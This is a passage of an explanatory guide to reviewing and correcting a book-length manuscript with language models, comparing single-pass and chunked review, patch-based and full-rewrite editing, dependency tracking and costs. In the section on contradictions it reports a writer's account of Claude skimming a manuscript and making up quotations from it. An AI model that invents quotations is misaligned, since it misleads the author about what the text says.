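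Only the three-pass reviewer was run on the test with planted contradictions. Using Claude Sonnet 4, it found 28.3% of them in one review, while a simple reviewer using the same model found 16.4%. When Teo and colleagues put all three steps into one prompt and tested it on a smaller set of papers, it found 24.8% and cost about two thirds less. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the model outline and examine the paper before it writes a review, which an author can ask for in a single prompt.

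Splitting a manuscript alone doesn't guarantee a better review. The program "coarse" sends each section to a separate agent, has another agent read for the overall picture, and then filters the combined comments. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, it found fewer planted errors than a single pass did with each of the four models they tried. With DeepSeek, for example, it found 20.7% of the errors, while a single pass found 31.0%. They suggest this is because it reports only the five to ten most important problems. That can't be the full explanation, because with DeepSeek it averaged 19 comments on the weaker papers in their other test.

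Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical, a reviewer that divides the work by type of question instead of by passage. Separate modules check general problems, mathematics, numbers and citations, and the citation module must read the cited papers. They tested it on 30 recent papers with 357 planted errors and compared it with single-pass reviews, which used either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a 978-line prompt with nearly all of Skepthical's instructions.

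| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence → long prompt | 60.5% → 61.3% | 63.9% → 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence → long prompt | 36.7% → 53.3% | 43.9% → 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence → long prompt | 11.9% → 37.3% | 11.1% → 51.1% |

Skepthical clearly led only on astrophysics, where reading the cited papers helped it most. On machine learning, GPT-5.5 with the long prompt did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. A shorter version of the prompt brought GPT-5.5 to 68.9% and 76.1%, within two points of Skepthical on both sets, so better instructions achieved most of what the more complicated system did.

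### Letting the model choose what to read

An agent can decide how to divide the text. The main agent keeps the manuscript as a file and sends another agent to, for example, read chapters 1 to 5 and list everything about the car. The main agent receives only the list, so its context window stays nearly empty. In recursive reading, the second agent can divide its part again. The main agent can also follow up a suspicion, which a fixed set of chunks doesn't allow.

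*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a one-level version on difficult web research, as well as summarising the history and deleting older search results. The table shows the average accuracy on three sets of questions.

| Method | Qwen3.5-397B | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything in the window | 54.4% | 51.8% |
| Summarise at a set length | 59.3% | 60.4% |
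| Keep only the latest results, with summaries | 62.9% | 60.2% |
| Send sub-agents | 64.9% | 57.5% |

Every method beat keeping everything in the window, but the best one depended on the model. Xia and colleagues recommend sub-agents only for models that are already good at working as agents. Part of the gain came from the models doing more work. On one set of questions, Qwen averaged 57 tool calls with sub-agents, up from 22. With everything in the window, both models often stopped early, and telling them to continue made almost no difference.

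Web research is more like searching for one known fact than reviewing a manuscript, so these figures can't be applied directly to a review. Zubeldia and colleagues tested reviewing by giving Claude Opus 4.7 the tools of Claude Code, which let it read files and run programs. With the one-sentence request, it read the paper, replied at once, and found 28.8% of the errors in astrophysics, against 36.7% for the same model without tools. With the long prompt, it found 61.0% against 53.3%, mostly because it wrote programs to check numbers and formulas. It never opened a cited paper, although it could have. An author who wants an agent to read every chapter should therefore say so and ask for a separate report on each one.

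### Correcting one sentence with the whole document attached

Local corrections may need very little context. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* compared two ways of correcting English-to-Korean machine translations. The model saw either one segment and its translation, or that pair plus the full document in both languages. Context ought to help because Korean often omits pronouns and marks politeness in its verbs.

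Three professional translators ranked five versions of 886 segments. GPT-4o-mini's corrections had an average rank of 2.22 when it was given the document and 2.39 when it wasn't, where 1 is best. The difference was just below the 0.19 needed for statistical significance. Automatic measures mostly favoured the corrections made without the document. Adding the document lowered GPT-4o's scores only slightly, but the similarity of Llama 3 8B's outputs to those of human editors fell from 21 to 6 out of 100, because the document was longer than that model could handle well.

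Attaching the whole manuscript to every grammar check is therefore unlikely to be worth the money. A short list of names, spellings and deliberate oddities gives the model most of the necessary context.

### Getting more out of a single pass

Some problems require reviewing the whole book in a single pass, and several easy steps can make that pass more effective. The easiest is to start a new conversation without old drafts or research notes, since unrelated files also made results worse in the editing tests.

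Another approach is to have the model quote the evidence before it reasons. Du and colleagues asked GPT-4o to quote the relevant parts of a long text, then put only those quotations and the question into a new, shorter prompt. This improved its already high results on RULER by up to 4%. For the novel, the author would first ask the model to quote every passage about the car, then ask in a new prompt whether the quotations conflict. The method works only if someone knows what to ask for, so in a general review the author can go through a list of likely subjects, such as ages, dates, injuries, journeys and who knows which secret.

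It may also help to ask one question per pass. When Rodionov and colleagues put two maths problems into a single request, accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points. Separate passes could check the timeline, the characters' knowledge and the loose ends, and reading the manuscript would cost about $0.96 per pass. The evidence is mixed, though, because Skepthical's separate modules did no better on machine learning papers than GPT-5.5 with all the instructions in one prompt. Those papers had a median length of nine pages, and a book contains far more to check for each question.

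Where to put the request is less clear. Putting it after the text keeps it close to the answer, and gpt-oss-20b often failed to follow an instruction placed 60,000 tokens earlier. But in the translation study, putting the documents first sometimes led models to miss the task or copy out the whole document. That study's final prompt began with the task, put the documents later, and ended with a reminder of the required format. For a manuscript, the author can state the task in one sentence before the text and give the full instructions after it.

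Finally, the author can repeat the review or use a different model. Multi-Layered Review found 28.3% of the contradictions in one review and 41.0% in four combined. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, but all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also accumulate when an author combines reviews.

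### The case for reading the book whole

Some researchers argue that splitting a text can only do harm. Anchan and Sen describe two recent proofs that a single agent does at least as well as a group working from the same information, provided that the single agent makes full use of everything in its window. The reasoning is that notes on a text can't contain more information about it than the text does, so passing notes between agents can lose information but never add any. The tests on long inputs show that models have often failed to make full use of their windows, but the case for splitting weakens as they improve at this.

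Experiments give the argument some support. In one study that Anchan and Sen cite, asking a single model several times and taking the most common answer beat six automated multi-agent systems on nearly every test, often for less than a tenth of the cost. In the same study, however, a division of the work designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 on a task with a lot of context.

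The best evidence for reviewing in a single pass comes from Zubeldia and colleagues. With good instructions, GPT-5.5 nearly matched or beat Skepthical, a much more elaborate system, in one pass. However, they used no paper longer than 20 pages, and Skepthical divides the work by type of question, so the comparison is weak evidence about dividing a book by chapter. Nguyen and colleagues did divide papers by passage, and the two strongest models still missed about 30% fewer errors that way. Two of the weaker models improved less, so there is no sign that the benefit disappears as models get better.

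The comparison by Nguyen and colleagues has a different weakness. OpenAIReview cost more than six times as much as a single pass, which would have paid for six single passes, and combining several reviews also raises recall. Multi-Layered Review gained 12.7 points from three additional reviews, while GPT-5.5 gained 11.8 from working passage by passage. These two tests are too different to compare directly, and a fair test would give both methods the same budget.

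Chunking may have less of an advantage with models released since these tests. GPT-6 Astra finds one of several similar passages almost perfectly in texts longer than a novel, which suggests a higher *g*, and its reviews of long texts may come closer to its reviews of short ones. By the break-even formula, for a hypothetical new model with *c* = 0.90, *s* = 0.85 and *g* = 0.60, chunking would find more only if fewer than 8% of the problems were cross-passage. A spelling check would still meet that condition, but a general review of a novel probably wouldn't.

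## Changing a long manuscript without damaging the rest

Once a review has produced a list of problems, a model can fix them by rewriting the whole document or by patching the affected passages. Patching protects the rest of the manuscript much better, but a model working on one passage may leave others inconsistent with it.

### What a rewrite and a patch put at risk

Suppose the novel needs 40 corrections, each replacing a sentence of about 30 tokens. If each patch contains the old sentence and its replacement, the 40 patches take about 2,400 tokens, compared with 120,000 for a full rewrite. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, writing the patches costs about $0.10 instead of $4.80 for the full rewrite.

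The difference in risk is even larger. At the invented rate used earlier, one wrong token in 10,000, a full rewrite introduces 12 unwanted changes on average, and they could be anywhere in the book. The patches introduce 0.12 on average, because only their 1,200 tokens of new text can put a mistake into the manuscript. A mistake in the quoted old text usually does no damage, because the software can't find the passage and leaves the file unchanged.

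When a model rewrites a whole document to make an edit, most of its output is copied from the original. In *Copy-as-Decode*, Liu (2026) examined 154 edits to short documents and 328 corrections to computer programs. Depending on the collection of edits, 74% to 98% of the tokens in the finished versions belonged to lines that the model could have copied whole from the original.

Rewriting does have one advantage, in correcting grammar. *Reviser* (2026) compares small models trained to write edits with equally small ones trained to rewrite. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rewriters scored 0.36 to 0.40 for grammar correction, while the editing models scored 0.27 to 0.32. But the larger rewriter did worse than the larger editing model at making biased sentences neutral. It scored 57.2 against 68.7 on SARI, which measures how closely the words a model adds, keeps and deletes match a reference edit.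 Returning every sentence unchanged would have scored 69.1, higher than either model.

These models had at most 300 million parameters, so the sizes of the gaps are a poor guide to how a commercial model would perform. Still, it may be better to rewrite a paragraph full of errors than to correct it word by word. The author can rewrite the whole paragraph and leave the rest of the manuscript unchanged by making that one paragraph the patch.

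### How software places a patch

In the most common kind of patch, the model quotes the text it wants to replace. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Text editor tool*, the quotation must match the file exactly, including spaces and indentation. So the quotation won't match if the model types a straight apostrophe where the manuscript has a curly one.

The quotation also has to be unique. If "She nodded." occurs sixty times in the novel, a patch that quotes only those words doesn't specify which nod to change. SpadeBox's *edit_file*, the documentation for one such tool, requires the old text to occur exactly once unless the user asks to replace every occurrence. It advises including enough surrounding text to make the quotation unique and rereading the file before each edit. Repeated text is an obstacle even for perfect patches. When Liu tested search-and-replace patches on documents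 whose correct final versions he already had, the patches reproduced those versions in only 81% to 94% of cases.

A patch can identify the text to change by line number instead of quoting it. This takes fewer tokens, but the numbers go out of date as soon as an earlier edit adds or removes a line. When Liu randomly shifted the line numbers in correct edits by at most one line, the share of documents that came out right fell from 100% to about 15%.

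| Method | What can go wrong | How the author would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Full rewrite | Changes anywhere in the document | Only by comparing the versions |
| Patch that quotes the old text | No match, or several matches | The software can reject the patch |
| Patch by line number | The new text replaces the wrong lines | Often only by comparing the versions |

When software can't apply a model's patch, the manuscript is unharmed but the fault remains. In *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026), a small model wrote patches for 64 Wikipedia passages, and the software could apply only seven of them (10.9%). The passages were almost undamaged, mainly because most of them were never changed. An author should therefore check how many patches the software applied as well as what they changed.

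### Checks before the software saves an edit

Software can also test an edit before saving it. Yang (2026), in *PatchWrite*, describes a system for scientific papers written in LaTeX, a format in which a program compiles a source file into a finished PDF. It works as follows:

1. The model receives the source with numbered lines and proposes new text for one range of at most 40 lines.
2. The software applies the patch to a copy of the paper.
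3. It compiles the copy and searches the log for serious errors. A PDF alone isn't enough, because the compiler often produces one even after an error.
4. It checks that every citation is already in the paper or its bibliography, and that every experimental number is in the laboratory's records.
5. If the copy passes, it becomes the new version. Otherwise the old version stays.

Yang planted eight kinds of fault in each of 24 very short articles, which gave 192 faults to repair. Every article also contained an unrelated sentence about a 12-layer encoder. Patching preserved that sentence in all 192 repairs, while rewriting the section preserved it in none.

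The zero does not measure how often models do damage, because scripts made both kinds of repair, and the script that rewrote the section always changed "12 layers" to "16 layers". The test is more useful as evidence about the checks, since all 192 rewritten sections compiled and passed the citation and number check despite the wrong figure. The patch's small size, rather than the checks, protected the sentence.

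In a second test, two language models wrote the patches themselves. The system accepted 75% of the patches from Qwen3.7-plus. All 48 failures had the same cause: the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format doesn't allow. After Yang added a sentence explaining how to delete a line, the system accepted every patch. But the share of accepted patches that fully repaired the fault fell from 94% to 85%, mostly because the model now disabled a faulty command and left its text in the file. The other model, Kimi K2.6, had 87.5% of its patches accepted, and nearly all its failures were on a fault that Qwen had handled without difficulty. So instructions that work for one model may not be enough for another.

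One accepted patch replaced an invented citation with a real one that belonged to a different claim. A similar check on a novel could confirm that a character called Marta exists, but not that she is the right person in the scene.

Yang and a friend also compared 16 pairs of finished articles without knowing which version was which, and preferred the patched one every time. This is weak evidence, because they were judging which version was more ready to submit if the facts must not change, and every rewritten version gave the wrong number of layers. They rated the prose almost equally, at 3.97 out of 5 for the patched articles and 4.00 for the rewritten ones.

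The articles were far shorter than a real paper, so the test doesn't show how well a model picks the right lines in a long manuscript. When a patch fails, the system rewrites the whole section so that the job still finishes, which brings back the risk of unwanted changes that patches are meant to avoid. An author using a similar tool should have it stop and report the failure instead.

### When a co-author is editing too

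A full rewrite can erase work that the model never saw. *REVGUARD* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen when an agent changes a paper's title. After the agent reads the file, a co-author rewrites a section. The agent then saves its old copy of the whole text with the new title, which erases the co-author's work. The title is right and the paper compiles, so there is no sign of a problem.

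RevGuard is their system for preventing this. Before any editing, a model turns the request into a contract tied to the current version of the file. The contract lists the files that the agent may change, the maximum number of changed lines, and passages that must stay exactly as they are. For a change to the title, it might allow two changed lines in one file and protect the author's name and the section labels. The agent prepares its edit, and ordinary software checks it against the contract. The software saves exactly the edit it has checked, and only if the file hasn't changed in the meantime. If the file has changed, the agent must read the new version or give up.

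Chen and colleagues tested several methods on 30 small LaTeX tasks, with three models and two runs each. In most tasks, the test software introduced a fault between the edit and the save, such as deleting a protected subsection.

| Method | Tasks completed | Planted faults that got into the saved file |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Patch without checks | 46 of 180 | 132 |
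| Patch tied to the file's content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Patch merged by Git | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

The test introduced the faults, not the models, so these figures show how much each method lets through when a patch goes wrong. They don't show how often that happens in ordinary use. Having a second model review the contract didn't lead to more completed tasks.

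Git is a widely used program that stores versions of files and merges different people's changes. It completed all 36 tasks in which the only complication was that someone had changed another part of the file or that the file had a newer version. It completed only 17 of the other 144 tasks, and all 123 faults in those tasks got through. A merge can detect that two people changed the same line, but not that a change was outside the request. Git may be enough for two authors who want to avoid losing each other's work, but they would still have to check what the model changed.

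Even a contract can't ensure that the edit is in the right place. In a later test by Chen and colleagues, an agent had to change the heading "What is Deep Learning?". Its edit obeyed the contract but replaced the first occurrence of those words, which was in a comment that never appears in the PDF, so the heading didn't change.

### A changed number and the words that depend on it

A model can damage a manuscript by changing too much, but even a patch that is correct in its own passage can contradict text elsewhere.

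*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tests whether models carry a factual change through a scientific paper. In one example, the number of documents in a dataset changes from 215 to 80. The paper also calls the dataset "medium-scale" and mentions "a few hundred items". Both descriptions are wrong for 80 documents, but a search for "215" would find neither.

The test has 122 tasks based on 89 artificial manuscripts. A program generated each manuscript from a set of linked facts, and a model then made the prose more natural. This gave Kruthof a full record of which sentences depend on which facts, something that real papers lack. There are 1,907 sentences to update, of four types:

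| How the sentence depends on the fact | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the number | "across 215 paper-like documents" | 65% |
| Uses the standard label | "medium-scale" | 12% |
| Uses a common paraphrase | "of intermediate scope" | 9% |
| Uses free wording | "neither tiny nor sprawling" | 14% |

The models updated nearly all the sentences of the first two types. On the hard sentences, which were paraphrased or freely worded, five systems scored between 14.8% and 70.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, but it left about a quarter of the hard sentences unchanged or made changes that didn't matter. A few of its other failures were correct deletions that received no credit, and counting them would raise its score to about 74%.

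When the same model first had to write a short plan, its score fell to 55.5%. It missed 74 of the 192 free-wording sentences it had updated without a plan, and updated only 23 that it had missed before. GPT-5 mini showed the same pattern. Kruthof suggests several possible reasons but doesn't test them. For example, the plan may have listed too few sentences and the model kept to the list, or planning may have made the model more cautious.

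Opus achieved its 70.5% by writing out the whole manuscript, which puts unrelated passages at risk. A model that goes through every sentence has a chance to notice each outdated one, whereas a model that writes patches has to find them first. EditPropBench includes a patch format too, but the systems in its main comparisons differ in both model and format, so it doesn't show which format is better for updating all the passages a change affects.

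Simple tools can make many of the needed changes. On a version of the test that mixed easy and hard sentences, plain find-and-replace updated 75% of the sentences, and four systems using language models updated 77% to 90%.

Real papers also contain claims of this kind, such as "large-scale" resting on a stated number. In an audit of 199 recent papers on language technology, a model found them in 37%. EditPropBench doesn't give the length of its manuscripts in words or tokens, or compare manuscripts of different lengths. Each has only 10 to 21 sentences to update, so the 70.5% figure can't serve as an estimate for a novel, where the same change might affect sentences in twenty chapters.

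### Mapping what depends on what

An editor who knows which passages depend on a fact doesn't have to rediscover them for every change. LEDGER, a system that Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, built at Microsoft, records those dependencies before editing begins. One of their examples is a 10,000-token paper in which the author wants to strengthen Theorem 2:

1. The software divides the paper into units, such as sections, paragraphs, figures and equations.
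2. It links the units in a graph, which is a network of items and connections. Some links stand for explicit references, such as "by Theorem 2". Others join a passage to an earlier one without which it would make no sense, such as a paragraph about "the optimality guarantee". Further links connect each section with its parts, and passages on similar topics.
3. For an edit, the software starts from the target and follows the links in both directions, to what the theorem relies on and to what relies on the theorem.
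4. It ranks these passages, with explicit references first and merely similar topics last, and gives the model as many as fit within a token limit. For Theorem 2, they come to about 1,200 tokens.
5. The model edits the theorem and the passages that depend on it.
6. The software checks that every reference still leads somewhere, looks for changed terms in linked passages, and flags related passages that have drifted apart in meaning. It then updates the graph.

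Wang and colleagues compared LEDGER with giving the model the whole document, using six models and 1,900 test cases. An edit counted as consistent if the cross-references still worked, the terms still matched, and dependent passages didn't contradict one another.

| What the model received | Consistent edits |
|---|---|
| The 4,000 tokens around the target | 44.2% |
| Passages on similar topics | 49.8% |
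| The whole document | 56.6% |
| Similar passages, with the sections around them | 63.5% |
| The same, with links between similar topics | 66.1% |
| The same, with links for dependencies | 70.8% |
| LEDGER, which adds explicit references | 76.5% |

Giving the model passages chosen only for their similar topics worked less well than giving it the whole document. A proof may share few words with the theorem it relies on, so a search by topic can miss the connection. Most of the improvement came from the links for dependencies and references.

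Shortening the input accounted for only part of the benefit. When Wang and colleagues gave the model the whole document but still tracked dependencies and ran the final check, consistency was 68.3%, more than halfway from 56.6% to 76.5%. Without the final check, it was 71.1%. An author who can't build a graph might therefore still benefit from giving the model a list of dependent passages and checking them afterwards.

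However, most of the 20-point gain doesn't seem to come from long documents. The whole-document method used an average of only 1,822 tokens per edit, including the output, which is enough for a text of fewer than 1,400 words. The paper describes its test documents as 5,000 to 100,000 tokens long, which contradicts this count. Unless the count leaves out much of the input, most of the documents must have been short.

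Only LEDGER has separate results by length. Its consistency fell very slightly, from 77.2% for documents of 5,000 tokens to 76.1% for 50,000 and 75.9% for 100,000. Without matching results for the whole-document method, we can't tell whether LEDGER's advantage grows with length. The comparison is also easier than real life, because each figure had four to six references to it whether the document was long or short. In a longer novel, Marta probably appears in more scenes.

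LEDGER would have other difficulties with a novel. To save time, it looks for unstated dependencies mainly between passages five to ten units apart, so it could miss the link between the sale of a car in chapter 4 and a drive in chapter 22. Even with this limit, a 10,000-token document with 100 units takes about 500 requests to a model. At the same density, the novel would have 1,200 units and need about 6,000 requests. Checking every possible pair would take over 700,000. Wang and colleagues also warn that the system may do less well on creative writing, which has no numbered theorems or figures to anchor the links.

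### Why some editing tools help and others don't

Differences in tools and edits may explain why LEDGER's results seem to conflict with DELEGATE-52, where models did worse with tools than without them. The agents in DELEGATE-52 had no ready-made way to patch a file and no map of what depended on what. They also mostly had to reorganise a whole document and then restore it. Reorganising sections was LEDGER's worst category too, with only 54% of those edits consistent, compared with 85% or more for improving a paragraph, adding material or updating cross-references.

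The design of the tools can matter more than the choice of model. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 210 tasks involving Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. For each task, a program checked whether the agent had made the requested change and left protected parts of the file intact. GPT-5.5 passed 13.8% of the tasks with a fixed set of document tools, 52.4% when it could run terminal commands, and 64.8% in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Adding written advice on each file type raised the Codex result only slightly, to 67.1%.

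Agents in the open programming environments could write a small program for the edit, run it and look at the result. An agent limited to fixed tools can do only what the tools' designers anticipated. Being designed for documents therefore does not by itself make a tool safer.

Editing a Word manuscript can also damage its structure. Some agents in DocOps turned tables into plain text or broke the heading levels, while the page still looked right. Many accepted a plausible-looking file without checking the change they had been asked to make. The test files were small, so length doesn't explain these failures. Averaged across tool sets, GPT-5.5 scored 72.5% on single edits and 23.7% on tasks that combined several documents. After an edit to a Word manuscript, the author should check the heading outline, footnotes and tables as well as the sentences.

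None of these tests compared how the same model edits the same book-length manuscript with and without a patch tool. The case for using patches on a novel therefore rests mainly on how they work. The model can't accidentally change text that it doesn't write out again.

### Carrying one change through a novel

A novelist who makes Marta the heroine's cousin instead of her sister can begin with a list of the passages this change affects. The list comes from many separate searches, and the last step is to look for passages it left out. The fall in Opus's score after planning may not apply to this method, because in that test the model wrote one short plan and then worked from it.

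**1. Freezing the starting version.** It helps to save a copy of the current manuscript and ask any co-author to stop editing until the change is finished. If that isn't possible, a merge program can combine both sets of changes.

**2. Listing the affected passages.** The writer can start with a word search for "sister", "sisters" and "sibling", then send the model one chapter at a time and ask it to quote every passage that assumes, even indirectly, that Marta and the heroine have the same parents. This takes little more processing than reading the novel once, and it can catch passages such as "our mother" that contain none of the search words.

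One round will probably miss some affected passages. If it finds 70% of 20, six remain. A second round that also found 70% would leave about two. But the same model is likely to miss the same difficult passages again, so a different model is a better choice for that round.

**3. Decide what to do with each passage.** This is the author's job, since many of the decisions concern the story:

| Passage | Decision |
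|---|---|
| "my sister Marta" | Change to "my cousin Marta" |
| "our mother", said to Marta | Change to "my mother" |
| The bedroom they shared as children | Keep, since cousins can share one |
| Marta in the front row at the funeral | Keep, but add a line explaining why |
| Marta inherits half the house | Rethink, because the plot depends on it |

**4. Patching one chapter at a time** The model should receive the chapter's current text and the decisions that concern it. For each change, it should quote the old passage word for word, with enough surrounding text to make the quote unique, and then give the new passage. If the software rejects a patch, the model should reread the chapter and write a new patch, not return the whole chapter.

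**5. Compare the two versions.** Word processors and programs such as Git can mark every difference between two files, which is more reliable than asking a model whether the versions match. Suppose the author approved 15 changes, each in a different paragraph. If the comparison shows 17 altered paragraphs, at least two contain changes the author didn't approve. If it shows 13, at least two patches weren't applied. Even if it shows 15, the author should read them all, because a patch may have changed the wrong instance of a repeated sentence such as "She nodded."

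Comparison programs work best when paragraphs stay where they are. Many pair up the paragraphs of the two versions, then look for differences within each pair. If a paragraph has been split in two, or a few of its sentences have moved to the next one, the program may pair the wrong paragraphs and mark unchanged text as new. Moving scenes and rewording them are therefore better done as separate steps, with a comparison after each.

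**6. Search for stale wording.** Repeat the word search on the new version. Then, in a new conversation, give a model the new text chapter by chapter and ask for any sentence that would make a reader think the two women are sisters. Leave out the list from step 2 so that the model doesn't just confirm it. Some of the sentences it finds won't be on that list, such as a neighbour's remark that "both girls have their father's chin". These go back to step 3, along with any contradictions the patches created, such as a cousin who now calls the heroine's mother "Mum" in one chapter and "Aunt Ruth" in the next.

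## A worked plan for a 90,000-word manuscript

An author who wants a whole book reviewed and corrected can combine the methods described so far. The plan below is for the novel with 30 chapters, 90,000 words and about 120,000 tokens. The token counts for each step are estimates. The costs are based on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Pricing* lists at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written.

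| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check that the whole text arrives | 120,000 | 2,000 | $1.04 | A marker sentence is missing or wrong |
| 2. Review the structure in a single pass | 120,000 | 10,000 | $1.36 | The comments would fit almost any novel |
| 3. List the facts, chapter by chapter | 120,000 | 12,000 | $1.44 | The list lacks a fact that the author knows is in the book |
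| 4. Review each chapter for local problems, with the list attached | 300,000 | 45,000 | $4.20 | A second run finds many new faults |
| 5. Look for contradictions | 386,000 | 45,000 | $4.89 | A quotation isn't in the manuscript |
| 6. Write patches for the approved changes | 130,000 | 15,000 | $1.64 | The software applies fewer patches than the author approved |
| 7. Compare the versions and reread the new one | 120,000 | 10,000 | $1.36 | A paragraph changed without approval |
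| Total | 1,296,000 | 139,000 | $15.93 | |

Structure comes before sentences because there is no point in correcting the commas in a chapter that the author then cuts.

### What could change the cost

The number of tokens the model writes is the least certain part of the estimate, because it includes the model's reasoning. If the model wrote three times as much, the plan would cost about $27. The novel may also take up more tokens than expected, since Anthropic says its models since Claude 4.7 split the same text into about 30% more tokens than its earlier ones did. At 156,000 tokens, the plan would cost about $21.

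Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends as a starting point for most everyday work, costs half as much as Fable 5.2. Developers can also halve the price of requests that can wait by sending them as a batch.

Caching saves money when several requests contain the same text. Reading the whole book three times in step 5 would normally cost $2.88. If the first request stores the manuscript for five minutes, that reading costs $1.20 instead of $0.96, but each later one within that time costs about two cents, which brings the total to $1.25. The stored text has to be identical each time, so the manuscript goes first and the question after it.

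Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, so reading the novel costs 6 cents in one prompt and about 1 cent chapter by chapter. OpenAI also raises the price of GPT-6 Astra for long prompts, but the threshold is 272,000 input tokens, which only a book more than twice as long as this one would exceed.

### Structure, facts and chapters

Before step 2, the author should write down the book's main weaknesses, and then check how many the model raises without prompting. LitReactor's *Human Editors vs AI Editing* (2026) describes an assessment by Claude Opus 4.8 of an early draft of a fantasy novel. The assessment correctly identified a meandering sequence and an underdeveloped supporting character. But it did not cover the relationship between the two leads, which was the novelist's main concern, and it contained nothing he didn't already know. This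 was a single book, in a column that argues for human editors, so it doesn't show how often models miss a book's main weakness.

An author can also test the model by asking a question they already know the answer to. In *LLMs Were Mostly (But Not Entirely) Useless at Extra-Textual Tasks*, the essayist and novelist deBoer asked Claude how prominent each character was in his new novel, and it put the protagonist in the bottom half. An author who gets an answer like that has reason to distrust the model's other judgements about the balance of the book.

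The list from step 3 should contain the author's intentions as well as facts from the text. Bellec recalls in *AI's Greatest Weaknesses* that for two weeks he uploaded only the manuscript of his novel to ChatGPT, which kept suggesting changes that would have undone important later scenes. He then added a second document with his rules and the reasons for certain plot choices, and usually showed the model only small sections of the book. He found the suggestions much more useful after that, but it is unclear which change helped more because he made both at once. In the example, the list has about 6,000 tokens, or 200 per chapter, and the whole list is sent with every chapter in step 4.

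One round of chapter reviews probably won't find everything. In Logic Matters' *Proof-reading, with a bit of help from LLMs* (2026), Peter Smith describes checking his textbook on category theory one chapter at a time with Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. When he checked it again after publication, Claude and Gemini each found more errors in the same files, but much less than half of these were found by both. ChatGPT then found still more, including over a quarter of the mistakes he listed as the worst. He recommends using all three.

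Running step 4 again with another company's model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, would cost $1.05. OpenAI lists that model at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

The overlap between the faults two models find also gives a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose one model finds 60 real faults, another finds 50, and 20 of these are the same. The second model found a third of the faults that the first one found. If it also found a third of all the faults in the book, there are 150 in total. The two models together found 90, so 60 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both models are likely to find the same easy faults.

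### Contradictions

Step 5 has three parts:

1. The model reads only the fact list and looks for entries that conflict. This takes 6,000 tokens, so the model can compare distant chapters without a long input.
2. The model reads the whole book three times, once for the timeline, once for objects and injuries, and once for who knows what. These passes can catch contradictions that involve facts missing from the list.
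3. For each suspected contradiction, the model receives just the two passages in a new conversation and decides whether they really conflict. The example allows 20,000 tokens for this.

DeBoer's experience suggests that this step is worth the money. His novel has almost two dozen named characters and keeps switching between past and present. He found Claude and ChatGPT more useful for checking continuity than for any other task he tried. One continuity error was a character fetching an object that had already been fetched in an earlier chapter. The models rarely invented problems but missed a few real ones. DeBoer describes himself as a sceptic about language models, so his praise for them at this task is more convincing than an enthusiast's would be, but he didn't count the errors.

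Questions about who knows what may need the most checking. The novelist Cusano asked Claude to track what a reader of his whole series would know and what a newcomer would know, and he had to correct it several times.

As with other comments, the author should search the manuscript for every quotation. In *Free Tool*, a writer revising a series of novels reports that Claude skimmed a large manuscript and made up quotations from it. The writer built a tool that splits the book into chapters and checks every quotation against the text.

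A correct quotation can still come with the wrong location. DeBoer once asked about chapter 5 when he meant chapter 6. Claude quoted the right lines from chapter 6 but, like him, said they were in chapter 5. If he had looked only in chapter 5, he might have concluded that there was no problem.

### Making the changes

If the author approves 150 changes, at about 60 tokens per patch, the patches take about 9,000 tokens to write. The plan includes another 6,000 tokens for reasoning.

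Reen (2026), in *From sticky notes to a full novel*, describes a similar process in a writing program he built. The model first reports the inconsistencies in the whole novel, then plans how to resolve them, then proposes separate edits that the user can accept or reject. The program also saves the old version of a scene when the user accepts the model's text. Reen says doing everything in one request produced mediocre results at every stage, but he gives no measurements.

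AI Central's *I Let AI Write Three Complete Novels While I Slept* (2026) describes a riskier method. Its writer gave Claude each complete manuscript, asked it in one request to find all continuity errors and plot holes, and then had it rewrite the affected chapters. He says this made the plots much more coherent. Rewriting whole chapters matters less when a model generated the novel overnight than when an author chose every sentence. Models also drafted the novel in Reen's project, so neither report shows how well its method preserves a human author's prose.

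In step 7, ordinary software marks the differences between the versions without using any tokens. The $1.36 pays for the model to read the manuscript once more and look for contradictions that the patches may have created.

### A test with 40 planted errors

The author can test whether the chapter reviews are worthwhile by planting 40 errors throughout a copy of the book. Of these, 24 are local, such as a missing word, and 16 are cross-passage, such as a character whose eyes change colour. LitReactor reports that Claude found every mistake planted in a single passage, but such a short test is weak evidence of how it would do with a novel.

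The author then runs a single pass and the chapter reviews on the same copy. The author also has to make a new fact list from this copy, because a list made from the original would contain the correct eye colour and give the answer away. The single pass costs $1.36, the new list $1.44 and the chapter reviews $4.20, for a total of $7.00.

Suppose the results are:

| Found by | Local errors | Cross-passage errors | All errors |
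|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Only the chapter reviews | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Only the single pass | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neither | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 16 | 40 |

The chapter reviews found 28 errors and the single pass found 18. To check whether chance could easily explain this difference, the author can use the exact McNemar test, which is designed for paired results. It ignores the 15 errors that both methods found and the 9 that neither found, because these don't favour either method. That leaves 16 errors that only one method found. If the methods were equally good, each of these errors would be equally likely to have been found by either method, like 16 tosses of a fair coin.

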